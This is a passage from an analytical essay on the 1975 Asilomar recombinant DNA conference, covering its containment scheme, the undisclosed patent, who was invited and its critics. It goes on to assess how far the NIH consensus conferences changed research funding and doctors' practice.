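The near-unanimous vote overstates how much the participants agreed on. Anderson, one of the sharpest critics in the room, voted yes. He told Fredrickson years later that he hadn't had time to consider all the issues and so couldn't be completely negative. The participants also hadn't seen the final text, because Berg and colleagues redrafted the statement after the meeting, using the votes, the discussion and later written comments. They removed a section on monitoring compliance, partly because nobody had discussed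 it. So the participants agreed on the principle of resuming work under containment, while five organisers settled much of the detail.

Narrowing the question was therefore only one of several things that helped. Brenner's session gave the participants a technical solution, and the lawyers gave them a reason to want one. Berg and colleagues thought the unscheduled sessions on safer bacteria and carriers had contributed to the result. Nobody can tell from a single meeting which of these mattered most.

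### Matching experiments to containment

Under the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules*, scientists estimate how dangerous an experiment could be and choose containment to match. The organisers defined four levels of containment.

| Level | Possible harm | Laboratory precautions | Bacteria and DNA carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Easy to assess and probably very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
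| Low | A new kind of organism, but no sign of greater danger | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols | Existing ones, until safer ones become available |
| Moderate | Significant disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure that keeps organisms in | Ones that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks, showers, changes of clothing, treatment of air and waste | Rigorously tested ones whose growth scientists can confine to the laboratory |

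Scientists clone DNA fragments by putting them into bacteria, which copy the fragments as they multiply. The organisers thought that DNA from warm-blooded animals was more likely than other animal DNA to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. For cloning random fragments of monkey DNA, they therefore asked for a moderate-risk laboratory, with bacteria and carriers proven to have limited growth outside it. Once a scientist had fully characterised a fragment and it was harmless, ordinary carriers would do, and the work could move to a low-risk laboratory when safer carriers became available. Random fragments of frog DNA needed only a low-risk laboratory from the start, but still with the safest bacteria and carriers available.

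The organisers also listed experiments that nobody should do yet. These included cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

Scientists who disagreed about how dangerous monkey DNA was could still accept the scheme's four levels, because a later committee could move an experiment up or down without reopening the whole agreement. The organisers expected such changes, and NIH loosened its rules substantially from the end of 1978.

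But the levels rested on very little evidence, as the organisers knew. They wrote that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first". Anderson and a colleague had brought data suggesting that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for participants to reflect on such evidence.

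### The research that participants asked for

The statement also contains a research agenda, nearly all of it about safety. The most urgent item was to build weakened bacteria and safer carriers, which the organisers thought could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". The bacteria would be unable to survive in natural environments, and the carriers would grow only in those bacteria, without spreading to others. Scientists would have to test both rigorously before relying on them.

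Little was known about how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab, and even less about whether added DNA makes them hardier or weaker. The organisers wanted studies of both questions, of whether the modified microbes could infect animals or plants, and of ways to detect an escape. They pointed out that molecular biologists don't usually do such experiments and would need help from people who study infection and microbial ecology.

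Work on safer bacteria moved quickly. In May 1975, NIH's advisory committee reviewed a proposed programme of contracts for building and testing them. NIH also supported a workshop on the subject in La Jolla, California, from 1 to 3 December. Participants concluded that some bacteria and carriers suitable for a high level of biological containment would soon be available. The advisory committee met in La Jolla over the next two days and voted item by item on its draft guidelines.

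This is some of the best evidence that Asilomar influenced what scientists worked on, because the dates fit and the subject is specific. But the idea predated the meeting. Pollack telephoned Berg in 1971 and suggested using a virus that doesn't grow in a gut bacterium, and the July 1974 letter asked NIH to oversee experiments on the hazards and to develop ways of limiting the spread of recombinant DNA.

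The meeting added a strong incentive to develop weakened bacteria. Participants made these bacteria a condition for some of the most attractive experiments, so many ambitious scientists needed someone to produce them. Nobody's next paper depended in the same way on learning how long bacteria survive in a river. An organiser who wants a recommendation to lead to research could learn from this, although the results were imperfect. According to Grace, the weakened *E. coli* turned out to be less crippled than scientists had believed.

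### The patent

The participants also never properly discussed money. In May 1974, *The New York Times* reported that bacteria carrying animal genes might one day make insulin. Niels Reimers, who worked in Stanford's technology licensing office, saw the article and approached Berg and Cohen about a patent. Yi reports that Berg had reservations about patenting academic work. Cohen hesitated but eventually agreed, and in November Stanford filed an application listing the inventors as Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the moratorium letter in July.

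Berg knew about the patent application before the conference. John Morrow, who had worked in Berg's laboratory, was first author on the paper reporting one of the key experiments, and Stanford's lawyer had asked him to give up any claim to be a co-inventor. Morrow refused, and wrote to Berg on 23 January 1975. On 10 February, two weeks before the meeting, Reimers described talks with Stanford's biochemists about how it would look to seek a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". In Berg's office, they considered transferring the invention to another organisation or abandoning the patent, but carried on as planned.

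Berg was "horrified" by the patent, in Cobb's words, and feared that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Yi concludes that few researchers knew of the application before or during the meeting. Robert Helling, another co-author who had refused to sign away his claim, did know. He asked Cohen about it at Asilomar and recalled that Cohen would not discuss it. This evidence does not establish whether the other four organisers knew.

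There is no sign that the patent made the rules more lenient. Cohen, one of the named inventors, belonged to the plasmid working group and so helped draft restrictions on his own field. But that group's report was the strict one, and he voted against the final statement. Cohen said he would not gain personally from the patent, and Stanford's lawyers said the same of him and Boyer. But Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976 to exploit the technique.

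Disclosure would still have mattered. Cobb argues that if the news had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich quick. He is probably right, which makes Berg's silence hard to defend. The participants were judging colleagues' advice about which experiments should go ahead, and they would surely have wanted to know that one of those colleagues stood to be named on a patent for the method.

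### What would have happened anyway

Grace interviewed Berg, Baltimore and the geneticist George Church for her assessment. She concludes that the hazards were almost non-existent, and that scientists still disagree about whether the participants should have realised this at the time. The meeting still achieved its immediate aims, since participants ended the moratorium and agreed on recommendations that funders adopted.

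Grace then argues that the precautions would probably have helped somewhat if the danger had been real. Suppose organisms escaped about once a month and better procedures halved the chance of escape. If the organisms caused brief stomach aches, that would prevent half of them. If one escape could destroy civilisation, it would delay the disaster by about a month. She also doubts that the participants would have shut down a large area of research in response to a shared sense of moderate risk, because many of them wanted to continue their experiments and avoid outside regulation.

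That is a useful test of the precautions, but evaluating the meeting also requires knowing what would have happened without it. The United States would almost certainly have adopted guidelines of some kind. NIH established its advisory committee in October 1974, less than three months after Berg's group asked for one. When the committee first met, it had twelve members apart from its executive secretary. Ten of them had been at Asilomar, so NIH would have heard from much the same people without the conference.

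Other countries had also begun to assess or restrict recombinant DNA research. A British working party reported in January 1975 that the research promised many benefits and that scientists could control the hazards with containment. In France, the government's science agency had imposed a moratorium through its grant reviews in the summer of 1974. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) also identifies the European Molecular Biology Organization as a key actor in issuing guidelines in both Europe and the United States.

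Asilomar's own effect was probably on the timing and content of the rules. NIH's committee had a text it could adopt at once, so American laboratories could restart under interim rules instead of waiting for the committee to write its own. A French committee later used the Asilomar guidelines to set safety limits. The emphasis on biological containment also owes a lot to the meeting, since Brenner's session and the overnight design work happened there. But NIH took another sixteen months and several drafts to produce its final guidelines, which it published in July 1976. Many scientists wrote to criticise an early version, most of them because they thought it too lax.

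The participants could not compel anyone to follow their recommendations, but NIH made compliance a condition of its grants. Companies did not have to follow the rules, though Grace reports that they generally did.

The NIH guidelines changed how scientists worked in the race to clone the gene for human insulin, but not their goal. Cloning the natural human gene required a laboratory with the highest level of containment. Boyer did not want to work in one, so in 1977 Genentech hired specialists to build an artificial gene, which avoided the restrictions on natural DNA. One of them, Arthur Riggs, later said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". Genentech's team made human insulin in bacteria the following year, and Yi argues that without Asilomar, someone else might have won the race.

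Enforcement was imperfect. In early 1977, a researcher at UCSF used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified to clone the rat insulin gene. The laboratory kept working with the clones for a time after discovering the breach, but eventually destroyed them. A writer who spent 95 days in Boyer's laboratory around then found that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

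Berg and Church told Grace that better laboratory safety was among Asilomar's most important results. The field had attracted many newcomers with little training in handling microbes, and the guidelines forced them to learn. But some of the improvement began before the conference. Mertz recalled that worries about tumour viruses in the early 1970s had led most scientists to stop pipetting by mouth and start building safer laboratories.

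Grace also thinks that the meeting may have averted government regulation, since Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA. It is hard to give the organisers credit for this, because their moratorium had brought the subject to public attention, and there might have been less threat of regulation if Berg and his colleagues had kept quiet. Fredrickson describes town meetings, lawsuits and bills in Congress and state legislatures for about five years afterwards.

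Avoiding regulation may not even have been good for the field. Some towns passed their own rules, beginning with Cambridge, Massachusetts. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local rules around Boston enabled the biotechnology industry to operate there rather than hindering research. The area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies.

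## Choosing whom to invite: who was left out and what it changed

Paul Berg had the final say over who came to Asilomar in 1975. He took suggestions from colleagues in America and Europe, and Cobb writes that historians have yet to study how he chose among the names. Critics think his choice determined the outcome, because a group of molecular biologists was bound to define recombinant DNA as a problem that molecular biologists could solve. Defenders of the meeting reply that a more varied group would not have agreed on anything.

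### Who was in the room

Reported attendance ranges from 140 to 155, partly because some writers leave out the journalists. Berg and colleagues counted 134 participants and 21 journalists. Fredrickson printed a list of 144 participants and 16 journalists that also names their employers.

Ninety of those 144 worked in the United States. The other 54 came from 15 countries: 11 from Britain, six each from France, Switzerland and West Germany, five from the Soviet Union, four from Canada, and the rest from Australia, Japan, Israel and six other European countries. Nobody came from Africa, Latin America, South Asia or China.

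Berg invited foreigners because, he wrote, non-Americans had to help produce the conference's recommendations if it was to have an international impact. Some Europeans suspected the Americans of setting up "a closed shop", in which they would go on exploring the technique while their moratorium held everyone else back. But the Europeans who came were a fairly narrow group too. Cassata and de Chadarevian found that more than half belonged to the European Molecular Biology Organization, then a private club of elite scientists who chose their own members.

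Almost all the participants were research scientists or officials of research agencies. Four worked for companies, including Merck and General Electric, and three ran safety programmes at NIH or its cancer institute. Judging by first names, about six were women. Four lawyers also attended, one of whom later wrote an account of the meeting. Three of them were law professors, and the fourth, Daniel Singer, was vice president of a bioethics institute and the husband of Maxine Singer, one of the organisers. In *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, Dworkin (1978) estimates that the scientists outnumbered the policy experts by about 35 to one.

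No trade union or environmental group was represented. As far as the list shows, neither were the technicians who would handle the bacteria every day. Science for the People, an organisation of left-wing scientists, complained in *Gene Implantation* that the organisers had invited almost only research directors. Brenner recalled a year later that "pretty old people" had done the real discussing, while the graduate students were "all very quiet".

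Few specialists in infectious disease took part. Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with epidemics of gut infections, said afterwards that all but "a mere handful" of the participants had almost no experience with dangerous microbes. He called them "a bunch of innocents abroad". Philippe Kourilsky, one of the French biologists, regretted the absence of ecologists "with a global point of view".

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, was also missing. He had isolated the first restriction enzyme, the kind of tool that made recombinant DNA possible, and he had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons. Cobb found no sign in Meselson's or Berg's papers that anyone had invited him.

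### The critics who stayed away

On Wednesday morning, the day before the vote, the participants received an *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA*. It came from Fred Ausubel, Jonathan Beckwith and seven other members of Science for the People, all at Harvard, MIT or Boston University. They wrote that decisions about this research "must not be made without public participation", and that they did not trust molecular biologists to regulate it wisely on their own. They wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had more of a say.

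The letter's signatories were themselves bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists, and one of them, Beckwith, had led the first team to isolate a gene. But the participants never formally discussed the letter. Brenner regretted that none of the signatories had come, and he thought most people had read the letter and thrown it away.

Berg invited at least one of these critics, Beckwith, who did not come. It is unclear whether Berg also invited Jonathan King, another signatory, but King said that attending would have been "a set-up", with "one left guy at a conference of a hundred and fifty people".

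Dworkin thinks staying away was the critics' only practical choice. If they had attended, they would have given the statement moral authority, whether they accepted a compromise or voted no and lost. By staying away, they remained free to attack it. Dworkin concludes that Asilomar had only "the appearance of consensus", because the people who disagreed most weren't there.

Dworkin also describes the critics as opposed to all recombinant DNA research, which would have made any agreement impossible. Their letter asked only for a longer pause and a wider debate. Berg could have tried to negotiate over those demands before the meeting, for instance by offering the critics their own session or a place on the organising committee.

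### Did the guests define the problem to suit themselves?

The best-known version of the democratic critique is *CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha. They argue that the scientists at Asilomar narrowed the question to the risks they knew best, chiefly the accidental escape of dangerous organisms. Once people accepted that question, they had to defer to the scientists, because nobody else could answer it. When members of the public later raised other worries, scientists could dismiss them as not understanding the science. Jasanoff and her colleagues think these people often understood it well enough but disagreed about how to live with the technology.

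Sheldon Krimsky, whose history of the controversy Fredrickson summarises, objected to the choice of participants, the limits on what they could discuss, the lack of public participation, the unclear decision process and the handling of dissent. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy "in private". The policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy argues that the meeting reinforced the idea that physical risks should be the main concern, while countries in the global South later saw other problems, such as patents on seeds. *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), the Ford School of Public Policy's summary of her argument, wrongly says the participants came only from the United States and Britain, but she is right that the South had no voice.

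Hurlbut went further in a 2025 article that the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted, arguing that self-regulation may win the public's acquiescence for a while but has ended up producing "reactive distrust". That is plausible but hard to test, because public trust in scientists depends on much else too.

The critics are clearly right that the meeting dealt with a narrow question, since the organisers said so at the time, but it is much less clear that the guest list was the reason. Some of the guests wanted a broader discussion, and the people running the sessions prevented it. The historian Susan Wright listened to the tapes of the last morning and heard participants repeatedly try to add a statement that some experiments were too dangerous to do under any circumstances, against firm opposition from Berg and David Baltimore. Dworkin recalls that when people asked about policy from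 the floor, the chairs ignored them or told them to wait until Wednesday night.

### Would a wider meeting have agreed on anything?

Alexander Capron, another of the four lawyers, brought many of the original leaders back to Asilomar after 25 years, together with historians, ethicists, social scientists and officials. In an article excerpted as *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing*, Capron reports that they agreed the 1975 meeting had succeeded only because the organisers kept to questions of safety. Writing in *Nature* in 2008, Berg similarly doubted that such a meeting could settle newer controversies, in which people have money at stake and irreconcilable ethical views.

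This defends what the organisers did in 1975, but not necessarily using the same method today. Capron himself thinks that a group dominated by scientists is now "too self-interested and unrepresentative" to decide about altering human embryos. The field has also grown. The researcher Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that only a tiny number of people did this work in the 1970s, so they could more or less keep it under control. Berg could fit people from many of the leading laboratories into one chapel, which nobody could do now.

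The anniversary meeting of February 2025 was a rough test of the defenders' claim. Its organisers invited people from six continents, including African and South American campaigners for engineered crops, European and American critics of biotechnology, Indigenous people, artists and social scientists. About a fifth were younger researchers. The participants spent several hours on how to measure the environmental risks of engineered organisms, which Cobb contrasts with the 1975 meeting's focus on laboratory workers. They reached no single agreement, as the defenders would have predicted, but the organisers had broadened both the guest list and the question, so either change could explain the lack of agreement.

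Inviting people to the meeting also didn't ensure that their subject was discussed. Critics of gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, were among the guests, but Cobb reports no discussion of gene drives. The organisers had also highlighted research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, but hardly anyone discussed it.

A better test took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for experiments that required the second-strictest of NIH's four levels of physical containment. The city council imposed a moratorium and had the city manager choose a review board of residents with no personal or professional interest in the research. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) lists a nurse, a social worker, two physicians, a businessman, a saleswoman, a homemaker and an engineer among the board's members.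 The board met every two weeks for more than four months and heard 75 hours of testimony from scientists on both sides, NIH officials and laboratory technicians.

The board agreed to allow the research but asked for stricter rules than NIH's, including checks for escaped organisms, studies of local people's health and a citywide safety committee. It also wanted the federal government to extend its rules to companies and keep a register of laboratory workers. Krimsky, who sat on the board, explains that NIH had concentrated on short-term risks, while a register would help researchers detect diseases that take years to appear. The city wrote the board's recommendations into law.

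Park and Thacher wrote for Science for the People's magazine and wanted more public control of science, so they had reason to present the board as a success. Still, the board's report counts against the idea that only specialists can reach a sensible agreement. The board also had advantages over Berg, because it had months rather than days and its members had no research of their own to protect. But its instructions limited it to immediate risks to health and safety, so its report doesn't show whether residents would have agreed about patents or the ethics of altering human genes. The Cambridge case suggests that organisers can invite a much wider range of people if they keep the question narrow and allow more time.

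### Would the missing people have raised the missing questions?

Several subjects that the participants set aside in 1975 became important later. A different guest list would probably have helped with only some of them.

| Subject | Who raised it in 1975 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Public control of the research | Science for the People, in its open letter | City councils and Congress took it up within about two years |
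| Biological weapons | The working group on plasmids | The Soviet Union secretly used the technique in its weapons programme |
| Patents | Nobody in open session | Universities and companies patented the methods |
| Releasing engineered crops | Nobody in detail | Lawsuits, import restrictions and a World Trade Organization case |
| Altering human genes | A member of the public, in a letter to Berg | International summits on editing embryos |

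The critics' case is strongest on public control. The absent scientists raised the subject in a letter, the participants ignored them, and within a year or so local people were arguing about it in Ann Arbor and Cambridge. Scheffler describes how the Cambridge debate turned recombinant DNA from a matter of national research policy into one of urban public health. If a few of the letter's signatories had spoken at Asilomar, the participants would at least have had to answer them.

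The guest list mattered less for weapons, because participants raised the subject and the organisers kept it out of the statement. Meselson could still have helped. His campaigning had contributed to the Biological Weapons Convention, and he could probably have told Baltimore on the spot that the convention covered new weapons.

Berg and several other participants knew about Stanford's patent application, but hardly anyone else did, so outsiders couldn't have asked about it. Requiring everyone to declare their financial interests would have done more good than inviting more people.

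Jasanoff and her colleagues say the scientists did not discuss crops because they felt they could not reliably assess the risks of deliberately releasing engineered organisms. At least three participants worked for agricultural or plant research bodies, so inviting people who knew about plants was evidently not enough to get crops discussed. Ecologists and farmers might have pressed the issue, as they did later. But nobody had an engineered crop to release in 1975, so they would have been asking busy people to discuss a problem that was years away.

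The question about human genes came from Kenneth Quade of Pembine, Wisconsin. He wrote to Berg shortly before the conference, reminding him of earlier warnings that the public should start discussing the moral and political implications of genetic engineering. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of these debates in Germany and the United States, this had been the central issue at the start of the 1970s. After Asilomar, people argued mainly about escaping microbes and who should regulate the research. Quade's letter shows that Berg could have learned from his mail what other people were worried about, even without a more varied meeting.

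Inviting more specialists in infectious disease might instead have led to looser rules. Few participants could judge the reassuring evidence that Anderson and a colleague presented about the standard laboratory bacterium. Scientists dismissed the danger of turning that bacterium into a serious gut pathogen only at a conference in 1977. So the molecular biologists' narrow guest list may have subjected them to two years of unnecessary precautions.

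### Evidence that guests change the agenda

A few people who brought unfamiliar knowledge to Asilomar seem to have had more influence than their numbers would suggest. Berg added Brenner to the organising committee because he wanted more Europeans, and Brenner then led the session that won the participants over to using weakened bacteria. The four lawyers invited spoke for little more than an evening, but several of the people who drafted the statement told Dworkin the next day that the legal discussion had greatly affected it. Dworkin had given one of the talks, so he may have been inclined to believe this.

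The evidence from medicine is more systematic. In *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research* (2015), Sally Crowe and colleagues compared the treatments that patients, carers and clinicians wanted studied with those in registered trials. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments these groups wanted studied, 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial trials.

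Most of the difference between 18% and 86% probably comes from companies testing what they can sell, which no workshop organiser can change. The 37% is more relevant, because charities and public funders are freer to choose what they fund. Judging by that figure, researchers left to themselves would study drugs about twice as often as patients and clinicians would like.

The true gap may be smaller. The priorities came from partnerships run by the James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative, and these partnerships discard any question that existing research has already answered. If researchers have tested drugs more thoroughly than physiotherapy or diet, the partnerships will have discarded more of the drug questions. The comparison also can't show whether researchers changed what they studied after seeing the lists.

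A James Lind Alliance partnership begins with a steering group of patients, carers and clinicians, who agree on a condition to cover. They run an open survey asking people what they want research to answer. Staff merge similar replies into clear questions and check them against published evidence. In a second survey, patients, carers and clinicians choose the questions that matter most to them, which produces a shortlist. A few dozen of them then discuss the shortlist in small mixed groups at a workshop and agree on a top ten. Researchers who don't also treat patients can't vote.

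The final meeting is about as small as a Dagstuhl seminar, but its participants choose from questions that a much larger group has submitted. Berg's committee, by contrast, settled nearly the whole programme with a few colleagues in one meeting on 10 September 1974. Berg invited Brenner to join a week later, and the open letter arrived when the conference was more than half over.

### What the remedies cost

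Organisers can open the guest list by advertising places. Krimsky suggested that Berg could have asked health organisations to nominate specialists in infection, requested papers openly, and approached environmental and occupational health groups, but admitted that the organisers would have risked losing control of the issues. Somebody also has to read every application, and a well-organised campaign can send dozens. An open call mostly helps people who can afford to come, so organisers who advertise places should also budget for travel. Naomi Kosmehl, a campaigner at Save Our Seeds, needed a grant to attend the 2025 meeting (Kosmehl, 2025).

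Quotas are more reliable, but they displace other people. Reserving a fifth of the places at a workshop of 30 means turning away six specialists. Reserving only one place turns away one specialist but achieves little, since a lone critic can't win a vote and may well share King's view that attending would be a set-up. After Asilomar, NIH added a handful of public-interest representatives to its recombinant DNA committee, but Jasanoff and her colleagues question whether this affected policy. A place on the organising committee probably carries as much influence as several at the meeting, because the organisers decide what will be discussed.

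An anonymous ranking before the meeting gives quiet people the same vote as Nobel laureates. The organisers collect questions, remove the names and ask both guests and outsiders to score them. A process as thorough as a James Lind Alliance partnership typically takes more than a year, which is too long for a fast-moving problem. A survey could be done in a few weeks but would reach fewer people. Ranking also favours questions that many people already understand. In 1974, a question about deliberately releasing engineered crops might well have come last. Organisers should therefore keep a place or two for questions that score badly overall but have a few strong supporters.

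Publishing dissent is the easiest option. At Asilomar, Andrew Lewis attached a one-page minority report to the animal virus group's recommendations, and the whole group moved towards his position within a day. The four or five people who voted against the final statement had no minority report, and historians had to work out from interviews who they were and what they objected to. But officials may find a statement with objections attached harder to use, or may pick out the objection that suits them. Participants may also try less hard to agree if they know they can publish their own version. Only people at the meeting can dissent from its statement, so the organisers would still need to print letters from outsiders, like the one from Science for the People, alongside it.

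## Getting recommendations funded: the NIH consensus conferences

Workshop participants can agree on what researchers should study next, but somebody else usually has to pay for it. The NIH consensus conferences should have had an advantage, because NIH both organised them and was the world's largest public funder of medical research. NIH started more research on the conferences' topics afterwards, but much of the increase probably had other causes.

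### How the programme worked

New medical technology was spreading quickly in the 1970s, and costs were rising. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who later wrote a history of Asilomar, thought that medical researchers should help judge which treatments worked. NIH held its first consensus conference in 1977. Most topics came from NIH's institutes, which specialise in areas such as cancer or mental health and award most of its grants. A small central office, the Office of Medical Applications of Research, chose among the suggestions and managed the conferences.

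Baratz's *Background Paper for the Committee to Improve the NIH Consensus Development Program* lists the office's 1988 criteria for choosing topics. A topic had to matter to public health and involve either a scientific controversy or a gap between what researchers knew and what doctors did. There also had to be enough evidence to answer the panel's questions, and the answers could not depend mainly on the panellists' values. The whole process usually took 12 to 15 months, though choosing a topic alone could take a year.

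A planning committee of NIH staff, the future panel chair and a few outside experts wrote four to six questions and nominated the speakers and panellists. The last question was normally about future research. In the 1980s, a staff member at the sponsoring institute decided how far back the literature search went and which keywords it used. By the programme's final years, an outside research centre prepared a systematic review instead. Months before the conference, the chair assigned each question to a few panellists, who outlined what an answer would have to cover.

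After a day and a half of public presentations, the panel wrote its statement in private, sometimes into the early hours of the third morning. NIH staff sat in to check facts and make sure the panel followed the office's guidelines, which barred panellists from directing recommendations at specific people or agencies. So a panel could write that a question needed more research, but could not ask a particular NIH institute to fund it. NIH also presented each statement as the panel's independent assessment and not as government policy. This helped protect the panel from political pressure, but it also meant that no institute had to reply.

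Official accounts disagree about when the programme ended. NIH Office of Disease Prevention's *Consensus Development Program* says that NIH formally retired it in 2013, after more than 160 statements. Murray (2014), *Developing a Strategic Plan for the NIH Office of Disease Prevention*, a set of slides by the office's director, gives the year as 2012. The later date fits better, because NIH's *Conference Statements* includes a consensus conference on gestational diabetes in March 2013. The earlier date may refer to January 2012, when NIH merged the central office into its parent office and said it expected to hold fewer conferences.

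NIH said it ended the programme because other organisations could by then do the job. Few groups had published reviews of medical evidence in 1977, but by 2013 many had, including the US Preventive Services Task Force and the Cochrane Collaboration. This was a good reason to stop writing treatment advice but a weaker reason to stop identifying research gaps, which NIH continued to do under a new programme called Pathways to Prevention.

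### What NIH funded after six conferences

The most direct test of the research recommendations is *Impact of the National Institutes of Health Consensus Development Program* (Portnoy, Miller and colleagues, 2007), which examined six conferences held between 1998 and 2001. The team searched government databases for related research activities in the three years before and after each conference. They counted several kinds of calls for research, shorter notices to researchers, and R01 grants, which support projects that scientists propose themselves.

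The total rose on five of the six topics and stayed the same on the other.

The totals are hard to interpret because they combine very different things. A call that leads to ten projects counts as one activity, as does a notice that leads to none. The totals may also include both a call and an R01 that a scientist won by responding to it.

But the main problem is that Portnoy and colleagues didn't compare the conference topics with any others, and NIH was funding more of almost everything. Congress doubled the agency's budget from about $13.7 billion in 1998 to about $27.1 billion in 2003. NIH had about 41% more money in the three budget years after a late 1998 conference than in the three years before it, and about 50% more in the case of an early 2001 conference.

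If activity on a topic had kept pace with the budget, it would have grown by about 40% to 50% without any conference, so increased activity on five of the six topics is weak evidence that the conferences caused the growth. Prices and the size of the average grant were also rising, so the number of projects NIH could support grew more slowly than its budget. On the other hand, institutes tended to suggest topics they already cared about, which may well have grown faster than the average topic.

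NIH could have found better comparisons in its own files, among the topics it rejected. Institutes and outside groups suggested more topics than the office accepted. According to Baratz, when a topic was unsuitable, NIH might hold an ordinary workshop or scientific meeting on it instead. Tracking the rejected topics over the same years would have controlled for the growing budget and for some of the institutes' prior interest. Some lacked enough evidence for a conference, so an evaluator would have to choose ones at a similar stage to the accepted topics.

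Better grant data would have helped too. In 2014, Murray told an audience of epidemiologists that NIH's methods for classifying its prevention research had "poor sensitivity and specificity" (they missed relevant projects and included irrelevant ones), and so could not show trends accurately. Anyone searching grant records by topic faces the same difficulty, including Portnoy and colleagues several years earlier, though Murray wasn't talking about their searches.

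### Asking the staff who deserved the credit

Portnoy and colleagues also asked NIH staff which of the later activities had come from a conference. They contacted the sponsoring institute's coordinator for each conference and other officials who managed research programmes.

Portnoy and colleagues then repeated the before-and-after comparison using only the activities that staff had identified. On this count, research increased on just two of the six topics. But this comparison uses the wrong baseline. Suppose NIH had ten projects on a topic before a conference and 20 afterwards, and staff say that eight of the 20 came from the conference. The restricted count falls from ten to eight, as if research had declined, even though staff credit the conference with adding eight projects. None of the earlier ten could have come from the conference, so the eight should be compared with zero.

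A simple count of the activities that staff credited to a conference is more useful. The count could be too low if staff didn't know about every project the conference led to, or too high if they credited it with projects that NIH would have funded anyway.

The coordinators had spent a year or more organising these meetings, so they had a reason to see results. Staff of the office that ran the programme had a similar reason, and some of them helped write the study. The study concluded fairly cautiously that the conferences "appear to have a positive impact", and recommended that future evaluators collect data as events happen and get more of the institutes to take part.

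The conferences probably led to some new research, but the study can't show how much. A few extra projects per conference would still be worthwhile if they answered important questions. Portnoy and colleagues' main measure can't show whether they did, because it counted any activity related to the topic, even if it didn't address the questions the panel had raised.

### Seven years after the brain injury conference

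Another way to judge research recommendations is to ask specialists several years later what has improved. Congress required NIH to hold its October 1998 conference on rehabilitation after traumatic brain injury. By October 2005, the conference's statement was old enough for NIH to label it historical. That month, more than 60 neuroscientists and physicians from 12 countries met in Johnstown, Pennsylvania, to review what had happened since the conference.

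They reached "a very bleak conclusion", according to the Conemaugh International Symposium's *Report to Congress*. More people were surviving brain injuries, but little had been done to substantially improve their recovery. Kristjan Ragnarsson, who had chaired the 1998 panel, gave his 2006 review of the research a more balanced subtitle, "Accomplishments and unmet goals".

The Johnstown group had a reason to sound bleak, since it was asking Congress for an extra $100 million a year for five years. Elsewhere in its report, it wrote that research had greatly advanced the understanding and treatment of brain injury. Both statements could be true. Seven years is a short time to plan a study, get it funded, develop a therapy and show that patients recover better. Scientists may have done much of the research the 1998 panel wanted without finding a treatment that worked.

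The lack of better treatments is therefore weak evidence that funders ignored the panel. To find out, someone would have to look for grants that addressed each of the 1998 recommendations. It would also help to know which of those grants were already under way that year.

### Why doctors heard the advice but mostly carried on

The statements were meant mainly for doctors, and there is better evidence about their effect on doctors. NIH commissioned the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, to find out whether the conferences had changed medical practice. The results appeared in Kanouse, Brook and colleagues (1989), *Changing Medical Practice Through Technology Assessment*, and in several related papers.

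Kaluzny reports in *Dissemination and Impact of Consensus Development Statements* that 41% of doctors in a national survey said they had heard of the programme. Cancer specialists knew it best and family doctors least. Doctors who had heard of it were more likely to teach or work in a hospital, spent more time on courses, and talked more with colleagues about medicine. Most of the statements appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, but reading that journal made no difference to awareness once RAND had allowed for doctors' specialties and where they worked. Posting the statements directly to specialists worked better, at least in a trial around St Louis.

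The RAND researchers examined the records of 2,770 patients at ten hospitals in Washington State to see whether doctors had changed their practice. They looked at recommendations from four conferences, on breast cancer surgery, hormone receptor tests for breast cancer, caesarean births and coronary bypass surgery. They measured how often doctors followed each recommendation in the two years before the conference and in a year that began nine months after it. Sox's *Effectiveness Research and Changing Physician Practice Patterns* gives the results for four of the recommendations.

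| Recommendation | Two years before | One year before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the breast and the lymph nodes in the armpit for early breast cancer | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| Test breast tumours for oestrogen receptors | 54% | 78% | 86% |
| Let low-risk women who have had a caesarean try labour | 6% | 11% | 29% |
| X-ray the heart's arteries when patients are first admitted with unstable angina | 14% | 29% | 24% |

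Sox thinks the conference may have increased receptor testing, because doctors tested a significantly larger share of tumours afterwards than in the two earlier years combined. But most of the rise came before the conference. Testing rose by 24 percentage points between the first and second periods and by only eight between the second and third, even though the second gap was longer. The slowdown doesn't show that the conference failed, because there was less room for improvement once doctors were testing 78% of tumours.

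The figures for labour after a caesarean look more like an effect of the conference. The share rose by five points in the 12 months between the first two periods. At that pace, it would have risen by about nine points in the 21 months before the third period began, but it rose by 18. Sox reports that this conference had no measurable effect, so the acceleration may be due to chance. Labour after a caesarean would still be a better candidate than receptor testing for a larger study.

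Across all the recommendations RAND examined, doctors' compliance rose more slowly after the conferences than before. Near-complete compliance doesn't explain the slowdown, because for six of the 11 criteria Sox describes, doctors complied in fewer than half of cases in the year after the conference.

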